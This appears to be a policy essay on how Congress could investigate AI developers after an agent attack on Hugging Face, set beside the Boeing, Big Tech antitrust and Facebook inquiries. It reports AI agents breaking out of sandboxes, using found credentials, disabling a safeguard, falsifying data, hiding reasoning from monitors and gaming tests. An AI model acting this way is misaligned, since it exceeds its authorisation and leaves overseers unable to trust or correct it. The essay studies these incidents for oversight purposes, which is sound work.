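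Hinton called the attack a "little Chernobyl" and said that AI was now designing better AI. He estimated that lawmakers had about a year left in which to do something, and little longer, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), citing NBC News, reported that John Kennedy was the only Republican senator who attended. Nobody took an oath or kept a transcript. Afterwards Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that little time remained to get real control over AI agents. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* reported that Lieu called the attack a real-life science fiction story and said people should control AI, rather than the reverse. Sanders spoke of growing urgency among members.

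None of them said in these reports that the briefing had changed their mind. Sanders had announced the day before that he and Casar would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence, so the briefing can't have persuaded him. Tegmark told Fox that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*), but he was one of the people trying to persuade them.

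A public warning the week before had a more visible effect. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives." The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reported that those who responded included lawmakers who don't often engage forcefully on AI. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of the House. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the situation "scary stuff" on television, though he also shared posts questioning whether Coxon was coordinating with nonprofits that donate to liberal causes.

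Sam Silverman, a policy adviser outside Congress, said it was the first time most politicians had "actually heard from a researcher," as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Politicians had earlier opportunities to hear from researchers. Marcus testified in May 2023, and the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified two months later. In April 2026 Sanders hosted a public panel of American and Chinese researchers at the Capitol.

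Congress had also tried private sessions. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, arranged briefings for all senators, including a classified one, and then nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with executives, researchers and civil society groups. Warren complained that individual senators couldn't ask questions in the morning session of the first forum. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue that the public and press couldn't assess the speakers' claims, and that the secrecy helps explain why legislation stalled. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, so it's hard to know how much the secrecy mattered.

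Private briefings let members ask basic questions without fear of embarrassment. But a one-hour talk can't teach them to judge whether Hinton is right about the year, and without a transcript, other experts can't correct him if he's wrong.

### Medicines and aircraft

Some people would say that none of this matters much. Members of Congress aren't pharmacologists or aerospace engineers, yet they oversee medicines and aircraft.

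Many of the questions a committee would ask don't require technical expertise. Finding out who let OpenAI's tests continue after a warning, or whether a manager overruled the safety staff, takes persistence and documents. Courts decide technical cases in a similar way, by having lawyers question expert witnesses. Expertise wouldn't solve everything either, because developers themselves don't fully understand their models.

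Congress can oversee medicines without employing pharmacologists because the Food and Drug Administration employs them. A drug company must give the agency its trial data, and the agency's scientists can reject the drug. If a committee suspects a mistake, it can ask those scientists what they saw and why they approved the drug. The Federal Aviation Administration plays a similar role for aircraft. For frontier AI, the closest equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has technical staff but depends on companies' cooperation.

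Members of Congress have sometimes been unhappy about relying on agency experts. In 1963 George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, said of the executive branch's scientific decisions that "we have to take a great deal on faith." Senator Edward Bartlett complained the same year that committees often got their expert advice from the scientists who would spend the money. Those scientists at least worked on government programs, whereas a committee that asks OpenAI about its models gets its technical advice from a company with a product to sell.

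Several proposals would give Congress an agency to rely on. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has called for a regulator like those for nuclear energy and aircraft, and Tegmark wants an "FDA for AI." The bill from Sanders and Casar would create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). KPCW's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson has said he supports guardrails but that companies, not Congress, must police safety. If Congress follows his approach, its committees will need more technical staff for AI than they need for medicines or aircraft.

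## What can records and witnesses reveal about an AI model?

A company's records and employees can show what its managers knew about an AI model and what they decided to do about it. Logs can show fairly reliably what the model did. But all this evidence may not settle why the model did it or whether it will do it again.

Investigators can't trace an AI model's behavior to particular lines of code, because what the model has learned is in its weights, which nobody can simply read. The source code that Senator Hawley requested from OpenAI would mainly show him how the company trains and runs its models. Ordinary products are usually easier to investigate. If an airliner's flight-control software pushes the nose down at the wrong moment, investigators can find the lines of code responsible, the specification the programmers followed, and the engineer who approved it.

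The same model can also behave differently in the same situation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company replayed situations in which an internal model had overstepped. The company cautions that the model wouldn't necessarily misbehave the same way every time, partly because of randomness. An investigator therefore has to find out how often a model does something and under what conditions, which can take thousands of runs.

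### The evidence a developer holds

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish | What it takes to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data records | What went into training and what staff filtered out | Whether a particular source caused a behavior | A data engineer; retraining a model to test a cause |
| Training settings and reward design | Which behavior the company rewarded or penalized | What the model learned from it | A machine-learning engineer |
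| Checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training | When a behavior first appeared | Why it appeared | Specialized chips, engineers and tight security |
| Evaluation results | Which risks the company tested for and what it found | How the model behaves outside the tests | Someone who knows how tests go wrong |
| Run logs | What an agent did, and in what order | Its reasons, or anything missing from the log | Search software, help from AI, and weeks of work |
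| The model's written reasoning | Signs of a plan, sometimes an admission | That a motive was absent because the model didn't mention it | The same as for logs |
| Internal messages | Who received a warning and how they responded | Whether the warning was technically correct | Lawyers and ordinary investigators |
| Release decisions | Who approved a release, on what evidence, over which objections | Whether the approved safeguards work | Lawyers and ordinary investigators |

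Developers publish very little about the first few kinds of evidence. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's training data in one sentence, as diverse datasets that the company filtered, in part to reduce personal information. To learn whether the data included accounts of earlier AI agents cheating on tests, a committee would have to ask the company.

Training settings show what a company was trying to teach its model. OpenAI says that Astra's training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions. The settings would show when the company introduced those penalties and how heavily they counted, but not whether the model learned to avoid that behavior. Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines a model that researchers had deliberately taught to cheat on coding tasks and then put through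 safety training. The model behaved well in chat afterwards but still misbehaved when it worked as a coding agent. Someone who looked only at the settings might assume that the safety training had worked.

Engineers can find out when a behavior emerged by running several checkpoints. OpenAI did this with Astra's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning, and found that the ability grew during reinforcement learning. It was still investigating why when it released the model. Checkpoints also matter because outside testers may not receive the version that customers get. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, had three days with a "near-final" version of Astra. A committee could ask what OpenAI changed after that.

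Evaluation results can depend on a sentence or two in the instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. When the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. A company could publish the second figure alone without saying anything false, so a committee needs the exact instructions used for each result.

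Run logs are harder to sample than a company's emails. OpenAI has found that each step a long-running agent takes can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved, so an investigator who pulled a hundred random log entries could miss the problem. A committee could also interview people who have already investigated an incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that the security company CrowdStrike checked key findings of OpenAI's investigation, so CrowdStrike's staff could be interviewed as well as OpenAI's.

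Witnesses can describe things nobody wrote down, such as a warning in a meeting or a test the team wanted to run but had no time for. They can also explain what a log entry means. But an engineer's explanation of why a model did something is usually a hypothesis, and the best follow-up is to ask which experiment the team ran to check it.

A model's account of its own behavior is unreliable. In a simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the testers asked about the falsification afterwards, the model sometimes repeated the false claims.

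### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers are trying to work out what happens inside a model between the question and the answer. If they fully succeeded, a committee could ask an expert what a model was trying to do and get an answer based on the model's internal workings. The Anthropic paper is a good indication of their progress so far.

As a model processes text, it updates a long list of numbers at each of its many layers. Anthropic's Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in the numbers at one layer would affect the model's tendency to produce each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later in the text. The researchers averaged these effects over 1,000 varied prompts. With these averages, they can convert the numbers from any point in the model's processing into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say, even if it never says them.

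The researchers tried this on the model that had learned to cheat, using 40 ordinary coding requests. One was for a function that checks whether a credit card number is valid. They made the model begin its reply with "I" and read the list at that point. The list included "fake," "secretly" and "fraud." A comparison model that hadn't learned to cheat showed almost no such words across the 40 requests.

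The researchers also examined a model that others had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored it, and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even when the question was unrelated to either, but never appeared among the comparison model's top 25.

These results are impressive, but the researchers had advantages that a congressional investigator would lack. They knew what was wrong with each model, so they knew which words to look for. They also had a clean model for comparison. Without it, "fraud" might have been an innocent association with credit cards. The paper calls the method approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, the method can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, which excludes many important ones.

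The method also requires access to a model's internals, so nobody can use it through an ordinary ChatGPT account. If OpenAI ran it on the model behind the Hugging Face attack and found signs of deception, a committee would have good reason to search the training data and question the engineers, but much weaker grounds for announcing what the model had intended.

### The model's written reasoning

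A model's chain of thought is more accessible because it is mostly in English. But the model produces this text the same way it produces any other text, and the text may leave out whatever determined the answer.

Researchers have tested this by adding a suggested answer to the question, such as "the answer is C." Models usually chose that answer, often when they would have chosen another without the hint, and then wrote out reasons for it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may be different today. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts a similar finding by Anthropic about another old model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model sometimes invented plausible steps towards an answer it had been given, and researchers could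 see this in its internal workings but not in its text.

A model's written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes evidence for this, and also evidence that models can keep "reasoning" long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's reasoning to see whether they change what follows, and finds that the effect depends on the task's difficulty. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked on very hard problems for a long time, so their reasoning is probably better evidence than a chatbot's explanation of an easy answer.

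Written reasoning may become worse evidence in newer models. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called monitoring of written reasoning valuable but "fragile," as Gizmodo noted when Astra came out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra acknowledged that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, mainly because it writes less, and sometimes nothing at all. Astra's wording is also more ambiguous. In coding tasks where both models got around a restriction, Astra often described the workaround as normal restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing the restriction.

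OpenAI also measured how well its models follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI gave Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do something forbidden without alerting the company's monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded.

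OpenAI points out that most of the worrying results come from tests in which it told the model to hide something. It also found that monitors do considerably better when they can see a model's actions as well as its reasoning, and it expects that many highly destructive actions would be obvious from the actions alone. A committee should likewise read the reasoning and actions together. If an agent wrote that it knew a server was off limits and then broke into it, that is strong evidence that it knowingly broke the rules, though the lack of such a statement proves very little about what it knew.

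### Tests that the model recognizes

In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop taking covert actions that broke its rules. In their tests the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that this belief made covert actions less likely. They couldn't rule out that the belief explained part of the improvement.

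Newer models are good at spotting tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of AI at work in evaluations from 333 transcripts of real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores may overstate what models notice unprompted. The transcripts of real use came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's actual traffic.

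A model can recognize a test without writing that it has. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical tool could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal signals of each of the six models studied, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale.

It is less clear whether recognizing a test changes what a model does. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs that a model regarded a situation as fake, it sometimes revealed malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches its developer's intentions, because the model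 seemed to recognize the evaluation.

Similarly, when Apollo tested Astra at the highest reasoning setting, the model mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw weren't substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Conversely, a model may misbehave in a test because it treats its environment as simulated. The AI Security Institute found that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, but couldn't yet tell how much this influenced the attacks. The institute doesn't accept this as an excuse, noting that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before attacking something outside their assignment.

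If a company tells a committee that its model passed a safety test, the committee should ask how often the model recognized that it was being tested, and what the results are without those cases. OpenAI has done this calculation for one of its tests of Astra, so the request isn't unreasonable.

### Did OpenAI know that its agents might overstep?

A committee could use Astra's system card to establish that OpenAI knew, before it released the model on 3 September 2026, that Astra might exceed its instructions.

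Before the release, OpenAI had Astra redo the final step of 54,218 tasks that employees had given to coding agents, using a simulated workspace. A monitoring model then looked for misbehavior and flagged 34 cases as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would probably not expect the behavior and would strongly object to it. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret credential in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. In another, Astra altered a safeguard that restricted which code could go live.

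The figure of 34 is only an estimate, because AI models both simulated the workspace and judged the results. OpenAI checked the simulation by asking a model to pick the real transcript out of each pair, and the model picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time. A model that couldn't tell them apart would have done so 50% of the time. But the committee doesn't need an exact rate to show that OpenAI knew about the problem.

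The system card doesn't show who decided that Astra's 34 serious flags were acceptable, or by what standard. OpenAI emphasizes that GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks, which shows that Astra is an improvement but not that 34 is few enough. A committee could find out who made the decision and what standard they used from the release approval document, emails and a few interviews, without access to the model.

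The same question is harder to answer about the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved, so the relevant decision was to let agents based on it run inside the company.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had given a few employees access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The employees told it to post the results of one experiment only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment, then published the results on GitHub, a public website for code. OpenAI paused access to the model and acknowledged that its existing tests had missed this kind of behavior. It then wrote new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access.

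OpenAI published this account on 20 July and wrote that it had restored access several weeks earlier, so some people at the company had almost certainly seen a model break out of its isolation before the attack of 10 to 12 July. That doesn't prove that the team running the cybersecurity tests knew. The best evidence would be messages between that team and the people who saw the breakout, and it would also be useful to know if there were none. OpenAI's security staff linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on the same day the company published the account, so the committee could ask whether the people who wrote the account knew about the breach, and whether the same model was involved in both cases.

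None of these documents would establish why the agents attacked. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass a test. The METR and Redwood researchers later pointed to the scoring program instead. OpenAI blames Astra's lapses on overeagerness and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. That may be correct, but OpenAI bases this explanation on the model's written reasoning.

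Researchers could test these explanations by rerunning the model under different conditions, such as with a task that has a valid solution or without a scoring program to attack. Any answer would still be probabilistic, and a committee might have to publish its report without an answer.

The cause of the attack matters for legislation. If weak isolation was the main problem, Congress could require stronger barriers around test environments. If training had taught the agents to pursue a score by any available means, stronger barriers would only contain the problem, and Congress might also want rules on how companies train and monitor agents. OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

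### What a committee can establish anyway

Some people conclude that Congress can't meaningfully oversee AI developers. They argue that if even the engineers can't explain a model, a subpoena will only produce documents that nobody understands, and executives can truthfully answer "we don't know" to the most important questions.

Even if nobody can explain a model's behavior, a committee can investigate the company's conduct, including whether managers ignored a warning or switched off monitoring. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI announced that all work involving Astra had to meet its strictest security requirements, and that a significant number of projects would stay paused until they did. A committee could check whether those projects stayed paused by comparing the list of them with records of what ran. Similarly, under an old common-law rule, a dog's owner is liable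 for a bite if they knew the dog was dangerous, and nobody has to establish why it bit.

"We don't know" can also be an important finding. If OpenAI couldn't explain why its agents reached the internet in May, a committee can ask who decided to resume the tests in July and what they thought had changed.

But the distinction between conduct and behavior has limited use, because a company can follow all of its procedures and still release a dangerous model. OpenAI claims, based on tests it ran afterwards, that its commercial safeguards would have stopped the attack. Emails could show that OpenAI ran those tests and reported them honestly. But someone with access to the model and enough computing power, such as an outside auditor, would have to rerun the tests to find out whether the conclusion is right.

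## What did earlier investigations of technology companies achieve?

Of three recent inquiries, the one into Boeing's 737 MAX airliner was the most successful. It showed how dangerous software got onto the plane and helped bring about a law. A House inquiry into Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google gathered a great deal of evidence, but Congress passed only minor parts of the inquiry's proposals. The Senate's 2021 hearings on Facebook publicized research that the company had kept from senators, but a former employee had already given the research to a newspaper.

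| | Boeing 737 MAX | Digital platforms | Facebook's internal research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigated | House Transportation Committee | House Judiciary's antitrust subcommittee | Senate Commerce's consumer protection subcommittee |
| What began it | Two crashes that killed 346 people | Concern about four companies' market power | Press reports based on leaked documents |
| Length | 18 months from March 2019 | 16 months from June 2019 | A series of hearings in late 2021 |
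| Main evidence | About 600,000 pages and two dozen interviews | Nearly 1.3 million documents and more than 240 interviews | Thousands of pages that one employee copied |
| How it got the evidence | Voluntary requests, after a subpoena threat | Mainly information requests | A leak |
| Laws that followed | New rules on certifying aircraft (2020) | Higher merger fees and help for state antitrust cases (2022) | A child safety bill passed only the Senate |

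### The Boeing inquiry

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. In both cases a faulty sensor set off the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines made the plane less stable in some conditions. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it.

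Days after the second crash, Peter DeFazio, the Oregon Democrat who chaired the House Transportation Committee, said he would subpoena Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) if necessary, according to Victoria Sarno Jordan's *House Transportation Committee chairman threatens to subpoena Boeing, FAA communication*. In April the committee sent its first requests for records and announced a web page where whistleblowers could contact it (House Transportation Committee, 2019).

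By mid-May, Boeing hadn't sent the committee a single document. An opinion piece, Sludge's *Trump's FAA Is Captured by Boeing and Only Ted Cruz Is Outraged* (2019), attacked DeFazio for hoping the company would cooperate when he could issue a subpoena. His approach worked, but slowly. By September Boeing had handed over a substantial number of documents, and DeFazio asked to interview several employees. HeraldNet's *House leaders want to talk to employees who worked on 737 Max* noted that he was still asking as a courtesy. The two managers who had run the MAX program gave interviews in May 2020, 14 months after the inquiry began.

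Boeing eventually gave the committee nearly 550,000 pages. The committee's summary of its methods in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) lists 23 letters, two dozen interviews and five hearings, but no subpoenas. Boeing had unusually strong reasons to cooperate, because regulators around the world had grounded its best-selling plane and federal prosecutors were investigating the company.

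### How the staff reconstructed decisions about software

The committee's staff worked out how MCAS became dangerous mainly by comparing emails, meeting minutes and test results from different years. These were the most important steps:

- **November 2012:** In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic." Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds.
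- **June 2013:** Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Their minutes warned that calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact."
- **December 2015:** A Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing delivered the plane with MCAS relying on one sensor anyway.
- **March 2016:** The two program managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign.
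- **June 2016:** After a test flight, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, although he saw that a pilot could end up fighting the system.

The staff then used these records to question the people involved. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, acknowledged approving the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on his engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. Yet the test result appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018. Similarly, whoever decided to resume OpenAI's tests in July 2026 could have been unaware that one team had seen agents misbehave in May.

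Other companies helped explain Boeing's motives. Southwest Airlines told the committee that its contract entitled it to at least $1 million off each plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and had an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

The records also exposed misleading answers to Congress. After a hearing in October 2019, DeFazio asked Boeing what it had learned from the crashes. The company replied that it had relied on industry-wide assumptions about pilots' reactions, which had turned out to be wrong. But its own 2012 test had already contradicted those assumptions. The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, said he couldn't recall any conversation with Boeing about the MAX between the two crashes. Emails that Boeing gave the committee show that in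 January 2019 he was arranging a call with one of its senior officials about the Lion Air crash, though the staff couldn't establish whether the call took place.

For this work, the staff mostly needed time to read and the ability to recognize an important email. They consulted engineers and software developers, but very little of the work required them to analyze computer code. Accident investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia were already working out why the planes had crashed, so the staff didn't have to. A committee investigating an AI developer would have similar emails to read but no comparable accident report.

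### What the aviation regulator supplied

The FAA provided about 42,000 pages, or 7% of the total, but they were especially useful because the committee could use them to compare what Boeing knew with what it had told its regulator. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared the ten-second test result with the FAA. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to these records would be the results of voluntary tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

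The FAA had also approved the plane's design, which gave the committee a legal standard to judge Boeing by. The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two sensors disagreed, but the warning didn't work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and kept delivering planes without telling the FAA or its customers. The FAA's acting head confirmed to the committee that the warning had to work because it was part of the approved design. By contrast, no federal agency approves an AI model's safeguards. If a developer switches one off, a committee may be able to show that this was reckless or contradicted a public promise, but it often won't have a specific rule to cite.

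In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime and kill more than 2,900 people. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came three months later. The committee could ask officials why they had accepted a risk that their own agency had estimated. For an AI system, such an estimate may exist only within the company that developed it, or may not exist at all.

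The committee also drew on an internal FAA survey, in which 43% of the safety staff who responded said the agency delegated too much certification work to industry. Much of that work went to Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorized to act on its behalf. At least four of them knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a Boeing survey that a whistleblower gave the committee, 39% of the authorized employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. These findings are a reason to be wary of any AI law that would let a developer's own staff certify its models.

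But the regulator was an imperfect source of evidence. The FAA first analyzed MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the first crash, and its draft analysis found that Boeing had complied with the rules. The Transportation Department, which oversees the FAA, was still producing records after 17 months and wouldn't tell the committee how much remained. It refused to hand over the draft analysis but let staff read it remotely.

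The committee mainly concluded that both Boeing and the FAA had failed, and that the rules were inadequate because a plane could comply with them and still be unsafe.

### What changed after the Boeing inquiry

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, three months after the committee's report. The act requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about their planes, including how systems like MCAS work and can fail. The committee had called for a disclosure requirement because Boeing had broken no rule by keeping the ten-second test to itself, and no other finding in the three inquiries led so directly to a law. The act also requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf.

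Congress might have acted without the inquiry. The crashes had killed hundreds of people, and the victims' families were campaigning for reform. The National Transportation Safety Board and an international panel of aviation regulators had recommended changes. The FAA had grounded the plane in March 2019, before the committee sent its first request. The inquiry probably influenced what the law contained more than whether Congress passed one, because it made public what Boeing's employees had known and how the company had avoided scrutiny.

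The inquiry deserves less credit for the prosecution, because prosecutors had run their own investigation. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, much of it compensation to airlines, to resolve a federal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Prosecutors tried only one Boeing employee, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

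DeFazio and his colleagues struggled to get the FAA to act on their findings. They complained in the committee's *DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA* that they knew of no FAA action against Boeing over the broken warning. In February 2022 they asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to investigate the agency's inaction, according to the committee's *T&I Chairs Request DOT OIG Review of FAA's Oversight* (2022).

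In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Roll Call's *Latest round of Boeing hearings prompts call for decisive action* (2024) reported that audits and investigations afterwards again found a weak safety culture at Boeing and insufficient oversight by the FAA. DeFazio had left Congress by then. Even when a committee discovers why a company took risks, someone has to keep checking whether it has stopped.

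### The digital platforms inquiry

In June 2019, without a disaster to prompt it, the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee began to examine how much market power Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google had, and whether existing laws and enforcement could deal with it. *Judiciary Antitrust Subcommittee Investigation Reveals Digital Economy Highly Concentrated* (2020), which announced the results, lists seven hearings, submissions from 38 antitrust experts, and interviews with more than 240 people, including competitors and former employees.

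The subcommittee sent detailed information requests to all four companies in September 2019, and their chief executives testified the following July. By then, members had internal documents to ask them about, including more specific evidence than senators had when they questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018. In a 2012 email exchange, Zuckerberg agreed with his finance chief that neutralizing potential competitors was one reason to buy companies like Instagram.

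The subcommittee's Democratic staff concluded that the four companies were using their control over online markets to stifle competition. They also blamed the government, finding that the Federal Trade Commission had issued only one rule defining an unfair method of competition in its first hundred years (EPIC, *House Judiciary Committee Reports on Competition in Digital Markets*, 2020).

Members of both parties introduced bills based on the findings in 2021, but neither chamber voted on the most ambitious ones. The companies had lobbied hard against them, and the parties had never fully agreed on solutions. The Hill's *Congressional antitrust report rips tech firms for stifling competition* described a "rocky effort" to win Republican support before the report came out. At the end of 2022, Congress did raise the fees for reviewing large mergers and let state attorneys general keep their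 antitrust cases in the courts they choose.

The inquiry probably influenced the lawsuits that followed less than their timing suggests. The Justice Department sued Google two weeks after the report, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook in December 2020, but both agencies had been investigating since 2019. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but another ruled in November 2025 that Facebook's owner, Meta, didn't have a monopoly, partly because its market had changed since it bought Instagram.

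The inquiry may have had more influence through its staff. Lina Khan, a lawyer who helped write the report, became chair of the Federal Trade Commission in June 2021, and the agency sued Amazon in 2023. An inquiry into AI developers could likewise train people who later work at a regulator, if Congress creates one.

### Facebook and Frances Haugen

Members of Congress had asked Facebook about its effects on children before anyone leaked its research. In March 2021 Zuckerberg told a House committee that, according to research he had seen, using social apps to connect with people could benefit mental health. In August Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked the company for its internal research on the subject. Facebook replied with a letter that did not include the studies.

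The senators learned the studies' contents from *The Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing articles about them in September. Its source was Frances Haugen, a former product manager who had left Facebook in May with thousands of pages of internal documents, according to *Whistleblower to Senate*. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook whistleblower says social media giant needs to be regulated* (2021) reported that some young users in Facebook's research said Instagram intensified suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. About a third of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

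Zuckerberg's testimony in March left out what his company had found about the harms, though it wasn't necessarily false, since some research finds benefits. Without the documents, members couldn't ask him about a particular study or which managers had seen it.

Haugen testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee on 5 October, five days after it questioned Facebook's head of safety. She said the company had repeatedly misled the public about its research, and she had already filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021). Facebook replied that news reports had mischaracterized the research and that Haugen hadn't worked on child safety.

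Facebook had a point about the research, because a survey of teenagers' impressions can't establish that Instagram caused their distress, and many of those surveyed said it helped them. Haugen's lack of experience in child safety mattered less, because Facebook's own researchers had written the documents. The documents were good evidence of what those researchers had told the company, though they couldn't establish how much harm Instagram did.

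Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram in late September, before either hearing, so the *Journal* probably deserves most of the credit. Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended. Dozens of states sued Meta over harm to children in October 2023, after their attorneys general did their own investigation. The hearings gave Haugen a national audience and senators a reason to write a bill, but they uncovered little that she hadn't already given to the *Journal*.

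### Which of these conditions exist for AI developers

AI companies produce the kinds of records that were most useful in the Boeing inquiry, such as test results, warnings from staff and messages about deadlines. But Boeing developed the MAX over more than five years and had to document much of its work for the FAA. An AI company may approve a new model after a few weeks of testing and a discussion in a chat channel, which would leave much less documentation.

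A committee investigating an AI developer could also seek evidence from other companies. Southwest and the firm that supplied some of the MAX's software both gave evidence about Boeing. In the Hugging Face case, a committee could approach Hugging Face and OpenAI's cloud providers. Confidentiality agreements might stop some of them from volunteering information, but a subpoena would generally override such an agreement.

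AI companies also have employees willing to speak out, as Jacob Coxon did after leaving Anthropic. But a company can dismiss a former employee's opinion more easily than its own documents. When congressional staff investigated Boeing, whistleblowers told them about problems, and they could then look for confirmation in the company's files. How much AI employees will tell Congress depends partly on whether the law protects them from retaliation.

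An AI model will be harder to investigate than an aircraft. The 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months, so its design was still relevant when the committee published its report. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face. A committee would therefore do better to focus on how the company makes decisions, since its procedures will probably change more slowly than its models.

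AI developers also face less public pressure than Boeing did. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, and no bereaved families sit behind the witnesses at hearings. Parents who blame social media for their children's deaths have helped keep Congress considering the Kids Online Safety Act. Without such pressure, a committee may find it easier to pass a narrow law than an ambitious one.

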